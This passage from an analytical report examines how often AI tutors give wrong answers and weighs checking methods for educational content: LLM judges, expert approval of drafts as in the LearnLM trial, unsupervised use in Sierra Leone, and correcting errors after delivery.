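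A judge may do better with more to compare the draft against. Petukhova and colleagues gave GPT-5 the conversation, the correct solution, a note saying whether the student was right, and an example of a good reply. GPT-5 had to reject any tutor's reply that contained a factual problem and classify the problem as an invention about the student's work, an invention about the task, incorrect feedback or some other error.

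Developers can use these categories to improve a tutor. GPT-5 approved 38% of replies by the small model GPT-4.1-nano and found an invented claim about the student's work in 78% of those it rejected. Petukhova and colleagues saw that one of their own tutor models often copied numbers incorrectly, so they trained it on 20,000 more pairs of replies, each with the numbers altered in one reply. GPT-5 then approved 70% of that model's replies, up from 60%.

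GPT-5 approved 96% of its own replies. The replies may have deserved that rate, but GPT-5 had also written many of the example replies it used for comparison, so it may have favoured replies like its own. Petukhova and colleagues asked human evaluators which of two replies was better overall, but this does not directly test GPT-5's verdicts on accuracy.

If a learner brings a problem from elsewhere and another model supplies the solution, a mistake in that solution could also lead the judge to approve a wrong reply or reject a correct one. Even with a correct solution, a judge may make the same errors as the tutor model if both were trained on similar text. Using judges from several developers should help with errors that only one judge makes, but not with a falsehood that all of them picked up in training.

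### A panel of judges for exercises

For each point to learn, such as the meaning of the U wave on an ECG, Campus AI writes multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, matching exercises or passages with a mistake to find. A panel of models checks these exercises and rejects about 36% of them before students see them.

Beauchesne and colleagues asked eight teachers to rate 446 exercises that had passed. The teachers had 7 to 34 years of experience and taught Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses in American high schools. They rated 86.5% of the exercises good, 5.6% confusing, 2.2% factually incorrect and 2.0% irrelevant. Another 3.6% had more than one valid answer.

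The 2.2% amounts to ten exercises, a low error rate for material that no person had checked. But an exercise with several valid answers can also mislead a learner, because the app may mark a correct answer wrong. Including these, 26 of the 446 exercises (5.8%) could have misled a learner. The ratings also depended on the teacher. Only 37 exercises had more than one rating, and both teachers rated 26 of those (70%) good.

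These ratings describe what students receive, but they do not show how much the panel contributed, because Beauchesne and colleagues report no ratings of the rejected exercises. Out of 1,000 candidates, the panel would reject 360 and pass 640, of which about 14 would be factually incorrect. The table shows what that would imply under three assumptions about the rejected exercises:

| Rejected exercises that are incorrect (assumed) | Incorrect exercises among all candidates | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
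|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2.2% | 36% | 36% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 72% | 34% |
| 50% | 19.4% | 93% | 22% |

All three rows are consistent with the published figures. In the first row, the panel finds factual errors no better than random rejection would. In the last, it stops 180 of 194 incorrect exercises. Some false rejections may still be worthwhile, since the panel could be removing exercises that are correct but confusing.

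Data on students' progress cannot settle the question either. Students reached an 80% chance of answering correctly after a median of 7.2 practice attempts, compared with 6.5 in earlier research on expert-designed material. But the app marked them against its own answers, so a student who learned and repeated a false answer would count as having mastered the point. Beauchesne and colleagues, who all work for Campus AI, acknowledge that they did not test students outside the app.

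The missing evidence would take little work to collect. The company could mix 100 rejected exercises into the next set that teachers rate, without marking which ones the panel had rejected. That sample would be more than enough to tell whether half of the panel's rejections are wrong or nearly all are correct.

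## The case for expert approval before delivery

Campus AI asked teachers to rate a sample of exercises that its software had already approved. People who favour expert approval want a teacher or another expert to read and accept everything before it reaches a learner.

The main argument for expert approval is about responsibility. A learner usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct, and nobody can hold a language model responsible the way they can a teacher, so somebody who can judge the explanation should answer for it. If a teacher approves a false explanation, a parent can ask how that happened, and the teacher can find the pupils who read it and correct the mistake.

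An expert can also notice errors that other checks miss. A calculator check can miss feedback based on the wrong table, but the lecturer who set the Munich exam would probably notice it. A teacher knows which version of SciPy the class uses. A tutor who has followed a chat can see that the model has dropped a correct objection because the student complained.

A reviewer can repair a draft as well as reject it. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, an automatic filter delivered 830, of which 2.4% were wrong. A reviewer who replaced each draft the filter stopped with a correct version would deliver all 1,000, of which 20 (2%) would be wrong. An unnecessary edit wastes the reviewer's time, but the learner still gets an answer.

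All of this depends on the reviewer knowing the subject and having time to read carefully.

### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of expert approval in live chats at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online mathematics platform, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching. The trial ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025 with 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 students aged 13 to 15.

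Eedi's multiple-choice questions have one right option and three wrong ones, each linked to a particular misconception. When students in the control group of 91 chose a wrong option, they received a hint Eedi's staff had written for that option. The other 74 students entered a chat instead. The software randomly assigned each chat either to a tutor working alone or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor, and the student's screen looked the same in both cases.

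LearnLM received far more information about each problem than a general chatbot would. Its prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. One question asked for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2, and the prompt included the working that leads to 16. The prompt also contained the student's year group and predicted quiz score, along with instructions to write short messages, ask one question at a time and never give the answer. The trial therefore combined expert-written material with expert approval, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

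The supervising tutor saw each draft before the student did and could approve, edit or replace it. The researchers asked tutors to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. Tutors approved 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) without changes. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji.

Most of the tutors' other edits had little to do with accuracy. Pacing was the most common reason, accounting for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking students to explain an answer they had already got right, and tutors stepped in when students became frustrated. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone.

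The researchers classed 33.6% of edits, or about 311 drafts, as improving "factual or contextual clarity". In their example, the draft asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph, and the tutor changed it to ask how many students were in the class. The draft was obscure but not false, so the total for this category is not a count of factual errors.

The researchers compared how students did after each kind of help. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability under the researchers' statistical model.

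| Outcome | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on retry | 65.4% [63.8–66.9] | 91.2% [88.5–93.6] | 93.0% [90.4–95.3] |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly, including the retry | 86.8% [85.7–88.0] | 94.9% [92.6–96.8] | 95.4% [93.1–97.1] |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% [54.2–58.2] | 60.7% [55.8–65.4] | 66.2% [61.1–71.2] |

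Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the first two measures. On the next unit, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised LearnLM chat than after a chat with a tutor alone, but the interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM with a tutor was better. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and supervised LearnLM may have no advantage over a tutor alone.

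The trial compared tutoring with AI drafts to tutoring without them. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* reads the results as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", which the trial did not test. A commenter on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* objects that only LearnLM's messages, not the human tutors', had a second reader. Supervised chats also lasted longer, averaging 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, and the extra time could explain part of the gain. However, some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these in chats without drafts, the trial would have understated the benefit of the drafts.

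### Errors that the tutors may have approved

The researchers report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In three, LearnLM misstated a detail of the exchange, for example by telling a student who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". In another, it gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 when repeating what the student had said, and the tutor changed this to 3. The fifth was a stray Chinese phrase, though it wasn't false.

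All five came from drafts that a tutor had changed. The main text describes an audit of the "full corpus", but according to the methods and appendix, the audit covered only the 926 edited or rewritten drafts. A language model first sorted the edits by purpose, then two tutors reviewed the labels and flagged anything false or harmful. The 2,691 approved drafts are in the denominator, but nobody appears to have checked them again.

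The 0.1% is therefore the rate of errors that tutors noticed and corrected, which is a lower limit on the rate of errors in the drafts. If r is the tutors' catch rate, and the audit found every error they had corrected, the full rate is:

share of drafts that were wrong = 5 / (3,617 × r)

If tutors caught half of the errors, ten drafts were wrong and five reached students. If they caught one in ten, 50 drafts (1.4%) were wrong and 45 reached students. The trial's results don't show which catch rate is closer to the truth.

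An expert could check a random 300 of the approved drafts in about three hours, at the 37.6 seconds that Pardos and Bhandari's undergraduates needed for a hint. If none contained an error, the researchers could be 95% confident that the error rate among approved drafts was below about 1%.

Even a full count would not show how LearnLM performs unsupervised. Tutors corrected bad messages before they entered the conversation that LearnLM used for its next draft, so mistakes had less chance to build on each other. LearnLM's short questions also contained few claims that could be false.

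No More Marking, a British assessment company, estimates that a student who used such a tutor in every mathematics lesson, without supervision, would meet about 12 errors a year. The estimate assumes an error rate of 0.14%, 50 messages per lesson and five lessons a week. Students in the trial used Eedi for only one hour a week and received far fewer messages, so at the same error rate they would see fewer than one error a year. Both figures would rise in proportion to any errors the human tutors missed.

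### How many students one tutor can supervise

The trial was poorly suited to measuring workload because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing their own messages. The LearnLM Team later ran an informal simulation to measure it, in which six tutors worked while six others played students. A new chat began every minute until the working tutor pressed a help button or left a "student" without activity for more than a minute.

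| | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Chats handled at the same time | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Average length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tutors handled about 50% more chats at once with LearnLM, but each chat took longer, so they completed only 16% more per hour. The tutor's pay makes up nearly all of the £0.861 cost per chat, since running the model costs only £0.0037. A company that removed the tutor would save more than 99% of the cost, which gives it a strong reason to stop supervising as soon as it believes the model is good enough.

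Based on the trial's figures, having tutors supervise a class of 30 would cost a school roughly £52 per lesson, compared with about 22 pence for the model alone. Students in the chat group had about two automatically triggered chats in each weekly lesson, so a class that size would start about 60 chats an hour and need one or two tutors on call. Mistakes also tend to cluster when a topic is hard, so the school would need spare tutors or have to accept longer waits.

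At full speed, the tutor also has little time to check each draft. A typical chat had about eight turns, so a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would see roughly 330 drafts and have about 11 seconds for each. In that time the tutor has to read the student's message and LearnLM's draft and, in about a quarter of cases, rewrite the draft. A tutor working at this pace would be responsible for every message but might not have examined each one closely. The simulation measured how many chats tutors could keep going, but not whether they missed more errors as the number rose.

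Approval also limits when students can get help. Eedi had tutors on call during lessons, but a student doing homework at ten at night would have to wait until morning unless another tutor was on duty.

### Later trials at Eedi

Eedi began a second trial with Google DeepMind in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students in ten schools, more than the 1,200 in the plan that Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registered. Each student stays in one of four groups:

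- Students in the control group receive videos and practice questions.
- One AI group chats with a model that knows the question, the wrong answer and the misconception.
- Another AI group chats with a model that also knows the student's past results and earlier misconceptions.
- The last group chats with a human tutor who has no AI suggestions.

A human tutor reviews, edits or rejects every message in both AI groups. The main outcome is a standardised mathematics test taken before and after the trial, which measures lasting learning better than performance on the next question on the same platform. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December.

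The trial should show whether more information about the student helps, and the researchers chose its size mainly for that comparison. It will provide little evidence about the value of approval, because once again no group uses the AI tutor without approval.

A larger trial may use a different arrangement. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a study of Eedi in 28 schools, with about 15,000 students planned, from September 2026 to June 2027. An AI tutor opens a chat after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins when the student asks for help. The registration does not mention anyone approving the AI tutor's messages. If nobody does, the student would have to notice that something is wrong before a person gets involved.

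### Letting tutors choose from suggestions

Tutor CoPilot gives the human tutor a larger part in the conversation than tutors had in the LearnLM trial, where the model wrote every draft and one click sent it to the student. The tutor writes to the student as usual and can press a button for three suggested replies. The tutor can edit one, ask for new ones, choose a different teaching strategy or ignore them all. Nothing from the model reaches the student unless the tutor has asked for it and selected it.

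Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave the tool Tutor CoPilot to about half of 783 tutors at an American online tutoring company between March and May 2024. The tutors' 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 and below grade level in mathematics. Students passed the lesson's short test in 66% of sessions when their tutor had access to the tool, compared with 62% otherwise. For the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

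The suggestions made up a small part of what students read. Tutors clicked on the tool about once per session on average. The estimated gain in sessions where they used it was 14 percentage points, which implies that they used it in fewer than a third of sessions. The study found no significant improvement in end-of-year test scores, although many students only occasionally worked with tutors who had the tool.

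These results are good evidence that suggestions can improve tutoring, but they don't show that tutors filter out errors well. Wang and colleagues measured learning and tutors' use of teaching strategies, but not how many suggestions were wrong. In interviews, some tutors said the suggestions were too advanced for the student's grade and needed simplifying.

The finding about lower-rated tutors complicates the case for expert approval. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among more than 800 papers, and also concludes that AI support can be especially useful to less experienced tutors. A company could sensibly respond by hiring cheaper, less experienced tutors and giving them better suggestions. But those tutors are probably also less likely to recognise a plausible mathematical mistake, so the person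 approving the message would no longer be much of an expert.

### Signing off lessons written in advance

Review costs much less per learner when many learners use the same material. An hour of a tutor's time costs £35.29 in the LearnLM estimate, which is about a third of a penny per pupil if 10,000 pupils use the lesson reviewed in that hour. A tutor reviewing live chats can cover only about 41 in the same time.

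Organisations do not always complete this review, though. *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn, 2026) describes a system that produced about 3,000 pages of training material on AI agents for working professionals. The plan for checking this material consists of automatic tests, sign-off by subject experts and a permanent record of the review. The automatic tests found no invalid cross-references among 268, but only five of ten chapters met the standard for ordering material so that learners could follow it. Accuracy was 95% on a sample of 20 examples. If that means one failure, it is consistent with a true error rate between about 0.1% and 25%.

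Nguyen and colleagues say they have fully specified the procedure for expert sign-off, but their records don't yet show that experts carried it out for all the material. At three minutes a page, reading 3,000 pages once would take 150 hours, so sign-off could easily fall behind a model that writes a chapter in minutes.

They offer outside evidence instead. Three learners used the material to prepare for a professional examination run for the chipmaker Nvidia, and all three passed. An American accounting body also approved a programme based on the material for continuing-education credits. Both are useful signs of quality, but neither replaces an expert reading the text, because a learner can pass an exam after reading some false statements, and the accounting body's standards cover a programme's design and delivery.

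Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials in England, leaves approval to individual teachers. Its lesson assistant, Aila, drafts a plan for the teacher to edit. In *Choosing AI for your school?*, Urquhart (2026), who works on AI safety at Oak, explains that Aila blocks some sensitive topics, such as self-harm, and that professional judgement sits "firmly with the teacher". Teachers tell Oak that accuracy is their main concern. Urquhart warns that teachers may miss errors, particularly if they are early in their careers or working outside their specialism.

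A trial with 464 teachers of children aged seven to eleven in 108 primary schools found that Aila saves time even when teachers refine the plans themselves. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning and resources, 49 minutes less than the comparison group. Teachers who were new or less confident in their subject were the most likely to save time. As with Tutor CoPilot, the people who gained most were probably those least able to spot a mistake. The time saved also does not show how carefully teachers checked the plans, and some of it could have come from checking less.

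### What public bodies require

The Department for Education's guidance *Generative AI* (2025, updated January 2026) sets out England's official standards for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. It doesn't require a teacher or other expert to approve an AI tutor's replies before pupils read them, and it sets no minimum accuracy for explanations.

Several of the standards still relate to accuracy. The Department for Education expects companies to test new versions before release, record prompts and responses, provide a formal complaints procedure and publish records of expert oversight. Products should also avoid sycophancy and unjustified confidence. These measures could help a school find errors and trace the pupils who saw them, but mostly after delivery. The standards mention a teacher's approval only once, as an option before a pupil switches from a coaching mode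 to one that gives full solutions more readily. Its purpose is to stop pupils avoiding work, not to catch false content.

Texas asks textbook publishers to sign affidavits stating that their authors have checked the material for errors (Texas Tribune, 2026). The issue came up because errors, including licensing mistakes, were found in Bluebonnet, the state's own curriculum, after the state had approved it. An affidavit makes somebody accountable, but the state can't learn from it how thorough the check was or how many errors remain.

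### Faulty lessons that reached pupils

There is only weak evidence that Bluebonnet is an example of unchecked AI content, as is sometimes claimed. The Texas Tribune reports that Laura DeWitt, a school board member in Colorado, found what she called "robot errors" in the materials. She inferred from these mistakes that AI had written the materials, but human authors make odd mistakes too.

Alpha School, a network of American private schools that relies heavily on AI, is a better-documented case. According to former employees and leaked company documents cited in 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, some of the AI-generated lessons do "more harm than good". WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) adds that pupils received illogical multiple-choice questions. Alpha told WBUR that it strongly disputes the "inaccurate and misleading claims"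 about its technology. The reports give no error rate, so they don't show how common faulty lessons were.

Scientific American relates the case to an argument by Hendrick, whose team works at Alpha, that software can bring better teaching to every classroom at once. Software can spread faulty lessons and corrections in the same way. The leaked documents suggest that somebody at the company had evaluated the lessons and found some harmful. Pupils benefit from such a judgement only if the reviewer makes it before the lesson goes out and has the authority to hold the lesson back.

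## The case for answering learners without a prior check

Holding back a faulty lesson does pupils little harm if the school has another one, but a student waiting for a live reply is stuck until it arrives. People who oppose prior checks think this usually does more harm than an occasional error, so they would send the language model's reply straight to the learner and deal with mistakes afterwards.

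An AI tutor that answers without a prior check can respond when no expert is available, and many learners have no tutor at any hour. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes NeuroBot TA, an assistant that 190 medical students could consult at any hour during a neuroscience course. Having an expert approve each reply would have required a neuroscientist on call all night.

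Human tutors also make mistakes, and nobody checks a private tutor's explanations before the student hears them. In a study by Phung and colleagues, experts judged about 8% of human tutors' hints for Python programs inadequate, though some of those were unhelpful rather than false. Models have also improved a great deal. The plain GPT-4 chatbot in the Turkish school trial gave the right answer only 51% of the time, while the leading models in *TrussTutor-Bench* solved nearly all of its problems.

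### The help a learner would otherwise get

On this view, the fair comparison is with the help a learner would otherwise get, which may be none. Suppose a correct reply does a learner an amount of good b, a wrong one does an amount of harm h, and a share p of replies is wrong. Then:

average value of an unchecked reply = (1 − p) × b − p × h

A learner with no other help gains on average as long as h/b is less than (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of replies that are wrong, h is the harm a wrong reply does, and b is the benefit of a correct one. If 2% of replies are wrong, the harm must be less than 49 times the benefit. If 10% are wrong, the limit is nine times.

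Checking replies before sending them reduces errors, but the delay can make some replies arrive too late to use. Suppose a correct reply has a benefit of b, a wrong one does five times as much harm, and a check cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. An unchecked reply is then worth 0.88b on average and a checked one 0.97b, so the check is worthwhile only if at least 91% of learners still get their reply in time to use it. If the check instead cuts errors from 10% to 2%, the values are 0.40b and 0.88b, and reaching 46% of learners in time is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but the case against checking seems good when the model is accurate and the check is slow, and much weaker when the check is a calculation check that takes a second.

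Few learners have nothing but an AI tutor, however, since they can open a textbook. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to study with textbook material alone, with an AI tutor after a period of independent reading, or with the tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students who could use the tutor from the start did significantly better than those who had to read first, which is some support for immediate help.

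Results over a whole school year are less impressive. *Turning Errors into Successes* cites a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, in which Oreopoulos and Low found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about the same as Khan Academy's exercises produce without a language model. Students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors, so they usually went without its immediate help.

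### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so the argument from unmet need is strong there. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial there with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Half of the classes were randomly assigned to spend two of their four weekly mathematics periods on Guided Learning for eight weeks. This feature of Google's Gemini app mostly responds to students with questions instead of solutions. The other classes had their usual lessons. No tutor read the model's messages before students did, unlike in the British LearnLM trial.

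Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 SD higher on a final test than students in the other classes, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th. This comparison includes everyone in the Guided Learning classes, however much they used it. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. With only 48 classes, though, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Without the adjustment for students' earlier scores, the estimate is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant.

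Stronger students gained most. A student who started one SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. Results also differed greatly between the two year groups, though this appears only in the appendix. Grade 8 gained about 0.35 SD, but grade 7 did slightly worse with Gemini than without it (−0.08 SD). Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so the loss may not be real, but the trial gives no sign that Guided Learning helped grade 7. Eleven teachers said that poor reading and writing hindered students, although scores on an earlier reading test did not predict who benefited.

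Google and Fab AI did not measure whether Gemini's replies were correct. They had another Gemini model sort the conversations by topic, by what students wanted and by what the tutor did. It classed 97.4% of messages as on topic, 76.4% of Gemini's messages as guiding questions and 2.1% as direct solutions. A guiding question can be on topic and still be based on a mistake. Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If half were Gemini's and 1% of those contained an error, students read more than 500 faulty messages that the analysis would not have recorded.

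The higher scores suggest that any errors did not cancel out the benefit on average, but some students may still have been harmed. Weaker students gained least, and they are probably also less able to recognise a wrong reply. Without a count of errors, nobody can tell whether this contributed to their smaller gains.

Teachers also supervised the students' use of the model. They set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, walked around while pairs of students worked, and then led a class discussion and summed up the lesson. This gave them several chances to correct an error soon after a student read it. One teacher described sending students back to the planned topic when a lesson on whole numbers drifted to angles.

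Such supervision has limits. Classes in the trial averaged about 37 students, so a teacher had about 18 conversations to follow, and two teachers said they struggled with the number of questions. Twelve teachers also said they had learned from Gemini. One had taught students to "put a zero" and learned from it that the zero is called a placeholder. This helps where training is scarce, but teachers are poorly placed to notice errors in material they are themselves learning from Gemini.

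### What a live conversation adds

There would be little reason to accept unchecked live replies if explanations written in advance worked as well. *Turning Errors into Successes* tested this in a November 2026 experiment with 400 American adults who could not set up an equation for a fence along a river. They practised on three similar problems and then took a test. After each practice attempt, one group saw only the correct equation, and a second also saw a pre-written explanation. A third group saw the same explanation, plus two or three sentences written by a model about any mistake they had made. The fourth group chatted with a Socratic tutor, which asks questions that lead the learner towards the answer.

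One practice problem involved 500 feet of fencing around a yard with a 10-foot gate. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500, leaving out a whole side because of the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. Conversations like this led to a correct answer after 131 of the group's 206 errors (64%).

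| Feedback after each attempt | Test score, practised skills | Test score, combined skills | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 46% | 6.8 minutes |
| Pre-written explanation | 48% | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Pre-written and personalised explanation | 42% | 36% | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic chat | 54% | 42% | 13.3 minutes |

On the practised skills, the Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. Participants also found the chat less frustrating and more interesting, even though it took nearly twice as long. But the 9-point difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the Socratic group's lead over the pre-written explanation group was about 6 points, which could easily be chance in groups of 100. On the question that combined several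 skills, the chat made no detectable difference.

The personalised explanations had no detectable benefit. Participants who received them scored somewhat lower than those who saw only the pre-written text, though not significantly. They had to read both the pre-written text and the explanations, and the personalised sentences may have been redundant. This evidence gives little reason to accept unchecked comments of this kind when an expert could approve a pre-written text.

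The Socratic tutor had the correct equation and the pre-written explanation in its instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that must solve the problem itself. The results don't include a count of false messages, but the researchers published every transcript, so someone could count them. The chats cost about 12 cents per participant, far less than the £0.861 for each supervised LearnLM chat.

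The experiment also doesn't show how much the language model helped beyond the benefit of trying again. The researchers point out that people could write guiding questions in advance for common errors, and that a program can ask learners to retry without using a language model. If prewritten questions worked as well, an expert could approve them once for all learners, and unchecked live replies would be needed only for unusual mistakes.

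### A university assistant that lowered grades

Some of the evidence from universities is unfavourable. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose half of the instructors to add an assistant to their courses, which used GPT-4o and retrieved from materials the instructor had selected. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 SD. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

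There is little reason to think inaccurate replies caused this. Liu, Sweet and colleagues collected grades, records of online activity, conversations with the assistant and survey answers, but their main findings don't cover how often the assistant was wrong. The researchers suggest that it displaced other learning activities. In about 74% of requests, students sought information, explanations or solutions, and in fewer than 1% they asked for feedback on their own work. Students who used the assistant were also more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions.

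However, only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and the other 85% could not have read a wrong reply. If the assistant lowered grades only among its users, their grades would have had to fall by about 1.9 SD (0.29 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student below roughly 97% of classmates. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that results this large with so little use are not believable. That seems right if the claim is that using the assistant lowered grades. Instructors may have taught differently once they had it, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which is quite possible with only 30.

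The study is also a poor test of tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students at the end of the term. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had no clear findings, and as of October the university was still holding off on a wider release. Barshay (2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*) contrasts this study with one of Goblins, a mathematics tutor for younger students. Students who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less, but they may simply have been more motivated.

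Controlled experiments give a more convincing reason for caution. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but those who lost it after about ten minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The researchers think that instant, complete answers lead people to expect them. If so, instant answers can have this effect even when they are all correct, and checking their accuracy would not prevent it.

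### Correcting errors after delivery

Opponents of prior checks still want some protection against errors, so they rely on softer safeguards. The simplest is a warning beside the chat that the tutor can be wrong. It is free and doesn't delay answers, but it leaves the checking to the learner, who usually knows less about the subject than anyone else involved. A report button has a similar weakness, because learners have to suspect an error before they can report it.

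Learners have less to do if errors are corrected afterwards. The software keeps every reply, and a slower check runs overnight. Suppose a tutor sends 10,000 replies a day, 1% of them wrong, and the company uses an LLM judge as good as Khan Academy's, which misses 41% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of accurate messages. The judge would flag 59 of the 100 wrong replies and 495 correct ones. Sending a correction for every flagged reply would mislead far more learners than it helped, so a person would have to review all 554 first. At 37.6 seconds each, as in Pardos and Bhandari's study, this would take just under six hours, compared with 104 hours to read every reply.

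Reviewing replies after learners have seen them helps later learners most. A reviewer who notices a recurring error, such as the wrong table on the Munich statistics exam, can reword the instructions before the next class uses them. Correcting a mistake about one learner's own homework doesn't help later learners in this way, because nobody else will receive that reply.

The main objection is that all these safeguards act after the learner has read the error. Bailenson (2026), in *An Explication and Classroom Field Study*, warns that hallucinations can seriously impede learning when nobody detects and corrects them. In the overnight example, 41 learners would never receive a correction. The other 59 would get one the next day at the earliest, after some had already handed in the homework or sat the test. Some might never open the message.

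How much a mistake matters depends on how soon it is corrected. A teacher in Sierra Leone could correct one in the discussion after the chat, before students had practised it further. A student working alone at night has no such discussion, so a quick automatic check would help that student most.

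## How often AI tutors are wrong in use

A quick check is more useful the more often the tutor is wrong, and published error rates range from 0.1% of messages to more than half of conversations. The different units explain part of this gap, but a large part remains when the rates use the same unit.

### Chatbots that teachers configured

The broadest of these counts comes from *EduWild*, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026. They analysed 900 conversations between adult users, mostly students, and 35 chatbots, on subjects including nursing, physics and public speaking. The chatbots came from a nine-week online course about AI for college and university educators. Participants wrote a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language, usually attached a syllabus, rubric or textbook, and could share the chatbot through a link.

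The researchers sorted failures into 29 codes: seven for factual problems, nine for breakdowns in the conversation's workflow, six for misreading the learner, and seven for poor teaching. A conversation receives a code if the failure happens at least once. "Incorrect content" means the chatbot "states false, fabricated, or miscalculated information, or misgrades a student answer". Other codes cover contradicting an earlier statement, ignoring the attached course material, missing a learner's mistake, and rejecting a correct answer. Missing a mistake and rejecting a correct answer overlap with misgrading, so the rate for incorrect content may leave out some of these cases.

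Two of the researchers independently coded 45 randomly chosen conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. They resolved their disagreements, refined the definitions and gave the refined versions to an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, along with ten other coded conversations as examples. The judge reached a kappa of 0.85 against the agreed labels and then coded the remaining conversations.

Incorrect content appeared in 91 of the 900 conversations (10.1%). In 484 (53.8%), the chatbot skipped a step that the teacher's instructions required, such as an opening check-in or a closing summary. In 149 (16.6%), it did something the instructions prohibited, such as writing a student's essay. Checking only whether statements were true would therefore miss the most common failures. Skipped steps were more common than incorrect content partly because the teachers asked for so much. The typical instructions for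 these chatbots ran to 500 words and included many steps.

The 10.1% figure is less precise than a sample of 900 conversations would usually give, because the five busiest chatbots account for 56% of them. It also depends on how accurately the judge detects incorrect content. The kappa of 0.85 combines all 29 codes, and a sample of 45 conversations would contain only four or five with incorrect content, too few to measure that accuracy. If the judge missed 41% of errors, as Khan Academy's judge does, and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 17%. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of accurate conversations, the true rate would be about 9%, and nearly half of the flagged conversations would contain no error.

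When the researchers exported the data, 30 of the 35 chatbots ran on Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.6. The conversations go back to February 2025, so the earlier ones probably used older models.

### Extra instructions that reduced errors

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the six most common failures with a "harness", a set of extra instructions added to the teacher's own. Before the conversation, the model lists what the teacher expects the learner to do, with a supporting quotation for each item. The chatbot opens by explaining its role. For each reply, the model receives the teacher's instructions, the list and six instructions, one for each failure. The instruction for incorrect content is to base claims on the available evidence, check calculations and state when the evidence is insufficient.

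The harness is meant to lower the share of drafts that are wrong. It is not a pre-delivery check, because no second model reviews the reply, but it can be used with any of the four approaches to checking.

The researchers tested it with 200 American college students, who acted as learners and used one of the ten busiest chatbots for at least three minutes. Half used the original chatbot and half used the version with the harness. The same LLM judge coded both groups.

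| Conversations in which the chatbot... | Original | With harness |
|---|---|---|
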